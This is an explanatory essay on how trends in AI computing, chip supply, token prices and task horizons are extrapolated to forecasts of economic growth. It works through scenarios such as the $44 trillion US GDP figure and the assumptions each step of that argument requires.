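# From AI scaling trends to explosive economic growth: the extrapolation and its assumptions

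## What does it mean to extrapolate AI trends to the whole economy?

Extrapolating AI trends to the economy means using a trend that researchers have measured in computing, such as the falling cost of a calculation, to infer how fast the total output of a country or the world will grow. Some people who do this conclude that growth could rise from a few percent a year to tens of percent. Others accept the same computing trends but expect growth to stay near its usual rate. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over a decade, with others who think world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% every year.

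One example comes from a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to a Reuters story in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), Clark told hundreds of government and finance officials that the US economy, now a little over $30 trillion a year, could reach $44 trillion by 2030.

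In the lecture text, which Clark printed in the newsletter *Import AI*, the $44 trillion figure depends on AI models being able to complete a broad range of tasks on their own and spreading quickly through the economy. Clark added that the result "sounds outlandish". The figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Anthropic's own institute that works out what three sets of assumptions about AI would imply for the United States. Clark quoted the most extreme of the three. Korinek, Jones and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions", and they attach no probabilities to them.

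Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, lists the three results for 2030 as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion. The extreme figure, $44.4 trillion, is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, which implies a no-AI economy of about $33.5 trillion and an AI contribution of roughly $11 trillion. Anthropic thinks the extreme case would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, and some economists who read a draft thought it was better treated as a thought experiment. In a 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark had predicted far lower growth of 3–5% a year, rather than the 20–30% that some technologists expected.

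### Output, growth and the 2% line

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Because prices change, economists value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year (2025, for the Anthropic figures) and call the yearly percentage rise in that value real growth. Dividing GDP by the population gives income per person.

US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold, as Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those years without visibly changing the long-run rate. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the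 managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay observes that someone who had known in 1970 that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper might well have forecast an unrecognisable economy, but growth stayed at 2%.

These two long, regular trends point to different futures when extended. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing down, in which case AI might only be the latest invention to hold the rate at 2%. But Jones also thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up.

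Economists explain growth in output by dividing it among its sources. Labour is the hours people work, and capital is the machines, buildings, software and other equipment they use. In the United States about 60% of income goes to labour and 40% to capital, so economists use those shares to weight the growth of each. If hours grow by 0.3% in a year and capital by 2%, together they add 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 2, or about 1 percentage point of growth. If output grew by 2%, the remaining point, which neither labour nor capital explains, is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. Korinek and colleagues also assume that TFP grows by 1% a year in an economy without AI.

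Better ideas are the main reason that TFP grows over the long run. As Jones explains in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, a million workers need a million computers to become more productive, but one new idea can make any number of workers more productive at once. Ideas come from people looking for them, and Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, concludes that living standards in the long run depend on growth in the worldwide number of researchers, while other contributions, such as rising education, are temporary. AI systems that do research matter so much to the argument because they would let the number of researchers grow without more people.

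### Faster growth, accelerating growth and a singularity

Small differences in a growth rate become large ones over time. Output that grows at a constant rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2% that takes 35 years, at 15% about 5 years, and at 30% about 2 years and 8 months. Over a decade, these rates multiply output by 1.2, 4 and nearly 14. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the subject, one participant calculates that ten years at 20% would bring about 90 years of progress at the 20th-century pace, the time it took people to go from covered wagons to rocket ships.

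Explosive growth means total output growing more than 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use nearly the same threshold, about ten times the growth typical of today's richest economies. Even Clark's figure falls short of this threshold, since growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15.4% in 2030.

The speed of growth is separate from its shape. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, whether 2% or 40%. In superexponential growth, the rate keeps rising. In a growth model, a singularity is the special case of superexponential growth in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows three invented economies that all start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2%, with the growth rate at each date in brackets.

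| Year | Exponential: rate stays at 2% | Superexponential: rate rises by 0.1 points a year | Singularity: output = 100 / (1 − year/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 20 | 149 (2%) | 182 (4%) | 167 (3.3%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 495 (6%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 885 (6.9%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 949 (7%) | infinite |

The last column reaches infinity because its doublings keep getting shorter. The first takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. No real economy can do this, so the formula must stop applying by that date. The superexponential economy would need 280 years to pass the 30% line. Yet at year 40 the two have almost the same output, so nobody could tell them apart from the level of GDP alone.

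The idea is older than modern AI. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) traces it from I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 without a mathematical model, to simple models by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999. Moravec's curve looks nearly exponential at first, and he thought the assumptions that produce the singularity were too optimistic.

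Writers on AI also use "singularity" more loosely. In *Import AI 480*, Clark defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. This definition implies no particular growth rate. The Bangkok lecture used the phrase "singularity-esque conditions" for the $44 trillion, though Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot generate a singularity. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) applies "economic singularity" to growth of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth, a path that is superexponential but stays finite.

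### Cost shares and substitution

Arguments about AI and growth rely heavily on the concept of a cost share, the part of total spending that goes to one input or task. If a café spends 4% of its budget on electricity and the price of electricity halves, it saves about 2% of its budget, whatever technology lowered the price. Jones applies this to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

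That calculation depends on how well software can substitute for everything else. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures this as how strongly buyers shift towards something when its relative price falls. If tea becomes 1% cheaper relative to coffee and people respond by drinking 2% more tea relative to coffee, σ is 2, and tea and coffee are substitutes. Cars and tyres are complements, with σ close to 0, because a driver still wants four tyres when they are half price.

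As computing gets cheaper, its share of costs rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to all other inputs. If σ is 2, firms use a hundred times as much of it relative to the rest, and relative spending on computing rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, they use only about three times as much, and relative spending falls to about a third of its previous level. The same price trend can therefore lead to computing taking up most of the economy's spending or a dwindling share of it. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 across tasks and acknowledge that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

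### The inference in five steps

The route from cheap computing to explosive growth has five steps, and each needs an assumption of its own.

1. Computing gets cheaper, and AI developers buy more of it. The assumption is that the trend lasts. A trend line records that engineers kept finding improvements up to now, and the inference needs them to go on finding improvements for as long as the later steps take.

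2. Cheaper computing becomes AI labour, which is work done by AI systems, counted in the human hours it replaces. Clark told the Bangkok audience that it had taken almost 40 years to produce one Jack Clark, whereas a company with enough computers can start thousands of copies of an AI system at once. The assumption is that a workable exchange rate exists between computing and human hours, and that it holds over a wide range of jobs. Acemoglu doubts the range. As AI Frontiers summarises the case, nursing, teaching and hiring have no clear measure of success for an AI system to learn from, and only about 5% of output is exposed to AI. Anton Korinek, lead author of the Anthropic scenarios, regards difficulty as a continuum that AI will climb.

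3. AI labour raises output. This assumes that the tasks AI takes over have a large cost share, that extra hours of AI work stay valuable once they are plentiful, and that firms reorganise themselves to use them. The last part has been slow before: AI Frontiers puts electrification at 40 years and computerisation at 20.

4. Higher output and AI research feed back into more computing. In the economic feedback loop, extra output pays for more chips, data centres and robots, which produce more output again. Ordinary machines cannot sustain this alone, because each new one needs people to work with it, so the loop assumes that capital can replace labour almost everywhere and that owners keep reinvesting. In the technological feedback loop, AI systems do the research that improves chips, algorithms and other technology. Here the assumption is that the supply of AI researchers grows faster than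 new ideas get harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites both mechanisms as grounds for taking explosive growth seriously. Clark's lecture leaned on the technological one, with a billion virtual scientists joining today's 10 million human ones. The $44 trillion hardly depends on it, however. In the model, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, a figure Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound, and nearly all of the gain comes from automating existing office work.

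5. The loop outruns every bottleneck. The assumption is that no slow-growing input remains essential, whether land, energy, physical work, official permission or human judgement. Jones points out that computers invert matrices at lightning speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. When σ is below 1, one essential task that improves slowly ends up setting the pace for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make this the theme of *Past Automation and Future A.I*, whose subtitle has such "weak links" taming the growth explosion.

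Few of the disputes are about the first step. AI Frontiers compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth, and attributes the range to three disagreements: which tasks AI can do, how readily institutions let it do them, and whether it can automate innovation. These disagreements are about the later steps of AI labour, output and feedback, so a sceptic can accept every computing trend and still expect 2% growth.

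There is also less direct evidence for the later steps. Engineers have recorded the price of computing for decades, but no economy has ever run on AI labour, so support for those steps has to come from growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn that such a prediction applies those models beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. Even odds also require high confidence in each step. If explosive growth needs all five steps, and each is equally likely once the earlier ones have happened, each must have a chance of about 87%.

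## Which computing trends are extrapolated, and how fast are they moving?

The first step in the argument from cheap computing to explosive growth combines seven trends. Four concern inputs to AI: the computing used to train the largest models, the world's stock of AI chips, the computing that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of training methods. Three concern outputs: the price of AI output, its speed, and the length of the tasks that models can finish. The inputs matter because more computing has produced better models in a regular, measurable way, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

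### Scaling laws

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and they learn by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how bad those predictions are, so a lower loss is better. To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models with more and more computing. They then plot each model's loss on the vertical axis against the number of arithmetic operations in its training on the horizontal axis. Equal steps along either axis stand for equal multiplications, such as 1, 10 and 100. The points fall close to a straight line, which on such axes means a power law:

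loss = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing used in training, a is a constant, and the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls.

When a model's loss follows a power law in computing, each equal percentage cut in the loss requires multiplying computing by the same factor. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated an exponent of about 0.05 for computing. At that exponent, cutting the loss by 10% takes 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2, times as much computing. A second 10% cut takes another factor of 8.2, for a total of about 68 times the starting amount. Cutting the loss at a steady percentage rate therefore requires computing to grow exponentially.

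In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) beat one four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computing but less text. The scaling curve can therefore shift, and Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, makes the same point about algorithms in general, which can improve the coefficients of a scaling law.

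Both papers dealt with this initial training on text. Developers now also spend computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also spend it at answer time, when a model writes out long intermediate reasoning before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gains increasingly come from these later stages, although more initial training still helps. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, its charts showed that scores on a mathematics exam rose roughly with the logarithm of computing for both reinforcement learning and answer time, the familiar pattern in which each multiplication of computing by the same factor brings about the same gain.

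The evidence for reinforcement learning is narrower than for initial training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

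Reasoning models also changed how quickly computing translated into higher test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, combines results from many tests into one index on its *Trends in AI* dashboard. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A curve fitted to earlier models could not have predicted this jump.

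### Training computing and chips

The computing used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones at any date, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to the same dashboard. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Training computing doubles every 5.2 months and has grown by a factor of about 10,000 over the period. Developers used more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones. The cost of a training run grew more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar bought more computing.

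By a widely repeated estimate, the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every seven months. Epoch AI obtained this figure by estimating quarterly AI chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and fitting an exponential curve from 2022. The fit gave growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

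In a newer estimate from October 2026, Epoch AI found slower growth: the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which raises any average that includes that year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In a five-year forecast, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies sales by about 390, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies them by about 98.

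Both figures describe new sales, although people often quote them as growth of the total stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7 times. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge, but if sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth eventually settles at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. These counts don't measure how many chips are already running, since delivery and installation take time.

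Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If the computing used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year while chip supply grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3, those runs take up a rising share of the world's computing, which cannot continue for many years.

### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grew by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The quantity of computing grew far faster, so most of the growth in training computing has come from spending more money.

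The growth behind this average was uneven. Computing per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters that include one big change of chip generation are limited evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also a gain of about 49% a year.

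Epoch AI used the peak speeds that manufacturers list, which real software seldom reaches. It also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also learn to get more out of the same computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the computing doubles efficiency. The paper's simplest measure is the time it takes to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

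But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a technique that speeds up a small model may do more or less for a large one. Loss on text also doesn't capture improvements in what a model can do after further training. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated earlier, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Cunningham and colleagues list the rate of progress inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

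### Output speed

The speed of AI output can mean the tokens per second that one user receives or that all the world's chips can produce. A provider can trade one for the other because chips process many users' requests together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines this trade-off for Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

In the idealised version of that calculation, a rack with 100 users sends each of them about 1,090 tokens a second and produces 109,000 in total. With 869 users, each receives about 770 and the total reaches 667,000. At that point the chips are doing arithmetic at full capacity, so doubling the number of users halves the speed for each and leaves the total unchanged. A chatbot may therefore answer faster than last year's because it runs on better chips or because fewer people share them.

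The world's total capacity to produce tokens is easier to extrapolate. Epoch AI estimates that, for a model of fixed size, it is growing 3.4-fold a year. Measuring only calculation speed may understate the gain, because moving data in and out of memory often slows a model down more than calculation does. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

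### Three prices of AI output

Developers sell AI output by the token. People measure its falling price in different ways, and the steepest fall is in the price per token at fixed quality, which researchers measure by tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Xing puts the price of GPT-4-level output at about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 and less than $1.50 two years later, a fall of more than 40-fold, or over sixfold a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score chosen, so a quoted rate means little without the score it refers to.

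The price per token of the best available model has not fallen steadily, because newer models keep replacing it. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, $150 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and $10 for GPT-5 that August.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. It expected the price of frontier access to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models. By its estimate, $300 a day, reportedly the limit for some Apple engineers, would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The forecast is an inference from supply and demand, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models being used are.

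People who want work done care about the price per finished task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. The number of tokens per task has been rising. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, explain that an agent reasons, uses a tool, checks the result and tries again, consuming tokens in every cycle. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, but this growth combines more users with more tokens per task. A closer clue is Epoch AI's October 2026 report that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. The number of researchers cannot have grown nearly that fast, so each must have been using far more.

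Falling prices and growing token use can push the cost of AI work in opposite directions. Suppose a short answer takes 1,000 tokens and a long programming job takes 5 million, at $10 per million tokens. The answer costs 1 cent and the job costs $50. If the price at fixed quality then falls sevenfold, the same answer costs about a seventh of a cent, but a customer who has switched from short answers to programming jobs with the newest model pays much more than before.

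*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole tests, which depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models.

### Multiplying the trends without counting twice

Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training computing grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about 13-fold. The uncertainties also multiply, so combining the ranges from Epoch AI and from Ho and colleagues gives annual growth of about 7-fold at the low end and 32-fold at the high end.

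Other multiplications count the same improvement twice, because several of the trends overlap.

| Trend | Change per year | What the figure already includes |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | × 5 | higher spending, longer runs, better chips |
| Chips sold, in H100 equivalents | × 2.5 | higher spending, better chips |
| Computing per dollar | × 1.49 | better chips, changes in chip prices |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | × 2.5 | better methods |
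| World capacity to produce tokens, fixed model | × 3.4 | more chips, better chips |
| Cost of reaching a fixed test score | ÷ 5 to ÷ 10 | better chips, better methods, sellers' pricing |

The growth in training computing already includes the gains from better chips. Spending on training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computing each dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.49. Together, these imply growth of about 5.2 times a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. Multiplying the fivefold figure by 1.49 again would count the improvement in chips twice.

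The larger error comes from counting hardware and algorithmic gains again on top of falling token prices. In Xing's model, the cost of producing a token equals the cost of energy divided by the product of hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency, so falling prices already include both gains. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year while the price at fixed quality falls to a seventh. Buyers get 14 times as much output of that quality. Multiplying 14 by 1.49 for better chips and 2.5 for better algorithms gives 52, nearly four times too much.

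Prices also fall for reasons other than better technology. Xing argues that providers with spare capacity have sold tokens below cost to win customers. When such subsidies end, prices can rise even while chips and algorithms keep improving.

### Test scores and economic value

A scaling law relates computing to a model's loss and, less precisely, to its test scores. It doesn't include prices or demand, so it cannot be used to predict how much anyone will pay for a better model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came mainly from scaling up initial training, and OpenAI described it as its largest model. As scaling would suggest, it scored higher on a difficult mathematics exam, about 37%, up from 9% for GPT-4o, the company's previous general model. But o3-mini, a far cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason, scored 87% on the same exam.

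GPT-4.5 also cost developers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per output token and 30 times as much per input token. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers within three months. It recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which it said performed as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. More computing had produced a better model, but the improvement was not worth the price when cheaper alternatives existed.

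### The length of tasks that models complete

One trend comes closer to economic value because researchers measure it in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean that the model works for two hours or is reliable on two-hour jobs.

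In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, an eightfold increase each year. Longer tasks are hard to calibrate. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged very wide confidence intervals. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

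ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard steps for a model. Difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early trend may therefore have been quick progress across tasks of similar difficulty.

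The length of tasks AI can complete is a result of effective compute, so a forecast that multiplies the two counts the same progress twice.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

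Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on the tasks that AI completes inside the company. At 80% success, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a long-run growth rate, but they are a direct check on whether test results carry over to paid work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index.

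## How is computing turned into a quantity of labour?

Forecasters convert computing into labour by choosing an exchange rate, the number of tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. Multiplying this rate by the price of a token gives the cost of an hour of AI work, which they compare with a wage. Dividing the number of tokens a stock of chips can produce per hour by the same rate gives a count of "AI workers". An error in the exchange rate therefore affects both results.

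### The cost of an hour's work

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* has worked examples of both conversions for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025. On programming tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million output tokens, that costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's time.

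That calculation leaves out the cost of reading. Agents reread files, instructions and their own earlier steps, and providers charge for this too. For an agent that reads 25 tokens for every token it writes, Epoch AI's May 2026 figures imply a total price of about $60 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and $12 for Kimi K2.6. If an hour's work takes 1 million output tokens, Opus 4.7 costs about $60, roughly the same as the engineer. The cost is $6 at 100,000 tokens and $600 at 10 million.

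AI work is cheaper than human work when the number of tokens needed to do an hour of human work is less than the hourly wage divided by the price per token. At a wage of $75 an hour and a price of $60 per million tokens, the limit is 1.25 million tokens. GPT-5's token use varied tenfold between tasks that take humans the same time, so the same model can cost less than a person on one task and more on another.

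The limit rises as prices fall. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an hour of AI work that costs $60 would cost less than $5 a year later, or about $46 if the job also came to need ten times as many tokens.

The cost of producing a token also depends on how a company runs its chips. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) compares two systems built from the same H100 machines. One machine of eight chips serving 16 users produces a million tokens for about $21, while a cluster of 96 chips does it for $0.26. A chip's output can therefore differ 80-fold depending on how many chips work together and how many users share them, so a chip has no fixed value in hours of labour.

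### The number of AI workers

To estimate how many human workers GPT-5 is equivalent to, Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens the model produces in a day. OpenAI was running its models on roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents at the time, which implied 10 to 100 trillion tokens. ChatGPT's message traffic implied about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a human working day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. The METR tasks imply 800,000 to 8 million tokens for the same eight hours, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Some older estimates instead came from dividing computing power by a guess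 at the human brain's computing power, a method that gives only about 100,000 workers.

OpenAI has since acquired more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its total at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with roughly half running models for users. If nothing else changed, that would raise the median to about 13 million workers.

The same division can be done at a global scale. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could write 6 billion tokens a second if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6 and each request involved reading 25,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens to read per request, they could write only 500 million a second. The table converts these figures into workers who each do eight human hours of work a day. The cost columns use the prices for 25,000-token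 requests.

| Tokens per human hour | Cost, Kimi K2.6 | Cost, Claude Opus 4.7 | AI workers, 25,000-token requests | AI workers, 128,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.20 | $6 | 650 million | 54 million |
| 1 million | $12 | $60 | 65 million | 5.4 million |
| 10 million | $120 | $600 | 6.5 million | 0.5 million |

If each task takes ten times as many tokens, each hour of work needs ten times as much computing, and the workforce shrinks to a tenth. Longer requests cut it by a further factor of 12. Long programming jobs, which include the most valuable AI work, tend to need both more tokens and longer requests, so the bottom right of the table may describe them better than the top left.

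Forecasts of how fast this workforce will grow differ almost as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models with a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing, so the number of copies of a fixed model that could run would grow 25-fold each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. After three years, a workforce of 7 million would reach about 110 billion at the first rate and 7 billion at the second.

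Both rates assume that developers use all the gains to run more copies of today's models. Both works acknowledge that developers could instead run fewer, more capable models. Genewein and colleagues add that better models may need much more computing, and that much useful work may require those models.

### What speed adds

Speed changes how soon a piece of work is finished, but not the number of workers in the table, because the same chips still produce the same total number of tokens.

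A single agent can be faster or slower than a person, depending on how many tokens a task needs. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that leading models wrote roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user. At 40 tokens a second, a task that needs 100,000 tokens takes about 42 minutes, and one that needs 1 million takes about seven hours. If a person needs an hour for either task, the agent is a little faster on the first and far slower on the second. Working around the clock, the agent would do about 35 human hours of work a day at the lower token count but only about three and a half at the higher one.

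New models are shortening these times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model took about 40 minutes per task on simulated office computer work and scored 72.6%, compared with about 75 minutes and 65.7% for its predecessor.

Running time can therefore be a misleading measure of labour. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. At 40 tokens a second, an hour of running time equals between 0.14 and 1.4 human hours, depending on how many tokens are taken to equal an hour of human work. The agents would then do the work of between half a person and four and a half people for each researcher.

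Faster work shortens only the parts of a project that do not involve waiting. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of work and 40 days of waiting for approvals, deliveries or test results. Agents that work around the clock at twice human speed do the 60 days of work in 10. The project still takes 50 days, and even infinitely fast agents could not finish it in less than 40. The wait can be long in AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more.

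Adding copies helps only if the work can be split. The economist Philip Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that standard growth models wrongly treat research as divisible among any number of virtual researchers. Someone still has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

### Train once, deploy many

Counting workers assumes a fixed model, but a developer with more chips can also train a better one. Epoch AI argues that AI output should therefore rise more than proportionally with computing. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas it has to pay for a separate education for each additional human expert. It can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than on training any one person.

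The argument has a short derivation. Let T be the computing that goes into training a model and I the computing that goes into running it. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so for a given T, output is proportional to I:

output = g(T) × I

Developers can also trade training against running. A less trained model can make up for its weakness by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. A developer can also spend extra computing on training a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one, and then save computing whenever the small model runs. Epoch AI assumes that dividing T by any factor x leaves output unchanged if I rises by x^c, where c measures how favourable the trade is. Choosing x equal to T shows that a model with training T and running computing I produces as much as a model with one unit of training and I × T^c of running computing. This gives

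output = k × I × T^c

where k is a constant. Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, twice the computing produces four times the output, half of the gain coming from more copies and half from a better model. If c is 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold, and if c is 0, it only doubles.

Epoch AI applies the formula to a toy economy in which AI systems make computer chips, all the chips go back into training and running AI, and none wear out. Each doubling of the stock of chips raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^c, so growth is superexponential.

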